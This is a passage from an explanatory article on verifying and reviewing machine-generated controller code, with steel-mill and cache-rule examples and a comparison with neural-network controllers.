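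The checking program also had faults. Before the researchers corrected it, it had "proved" that 63 controllers never remove less from a thicker slab, although it had only checked a constant. The best controller was one of the 63, and it violates that requirement.

Running several controllers in the simulator before each job and using the one with the best result reduced the number of stalls. One group of four controllers failed in only one of the 42 scenarios, and another group completed them all. This works for a steel mill, where a simulation takes less than a second and there is time to run it. In congestion control, there is no time to run simulations, and the traffic isn't known in advance.

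### What code makes easier

Review is easier when generated rules all have the same form. Vulcan's engineers wrote one 74-line template for all 32 cache settings, so a reviewer knows in advance which measurements each rule can use and what it returns. Debugging is easier too, because an engineer can correct the comparison in the steel controller without touching its temperature control, whereas retraining a neural network can't confine a change to one part. Engineers can remove a bad rule by restoring the old function, with no separate prediction service to shut down. They still have to maintain the simulator and the scoring function if they want to repeat the search when workloads change.

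Engineers cannot tell from code which conditions will occur. One of PolicySmith's cache rules adds 50 points to an object that users have requested more often than 70% of the others, and subtracts 5 points from the rest. An object that crosses this threshold gains 55 points, almost as much as from three extra requests. An engineer can find the threshold in the code and test both sides of it, but what users request determines whether many objects will cross it at once and whether that would do any harm. Dwivedula and colleagues rely on other tools to detect changes in the workload, and they list robustness to such changes as an open question.

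Operators therefore still need to search for bad scenarios, as ReGuard and LENS do for learned controllers. Unless operators can prove a limit on the losses or enforce one from outside, a four-term formula in the break-even example needs the same 750 days without a failure as a neural network.
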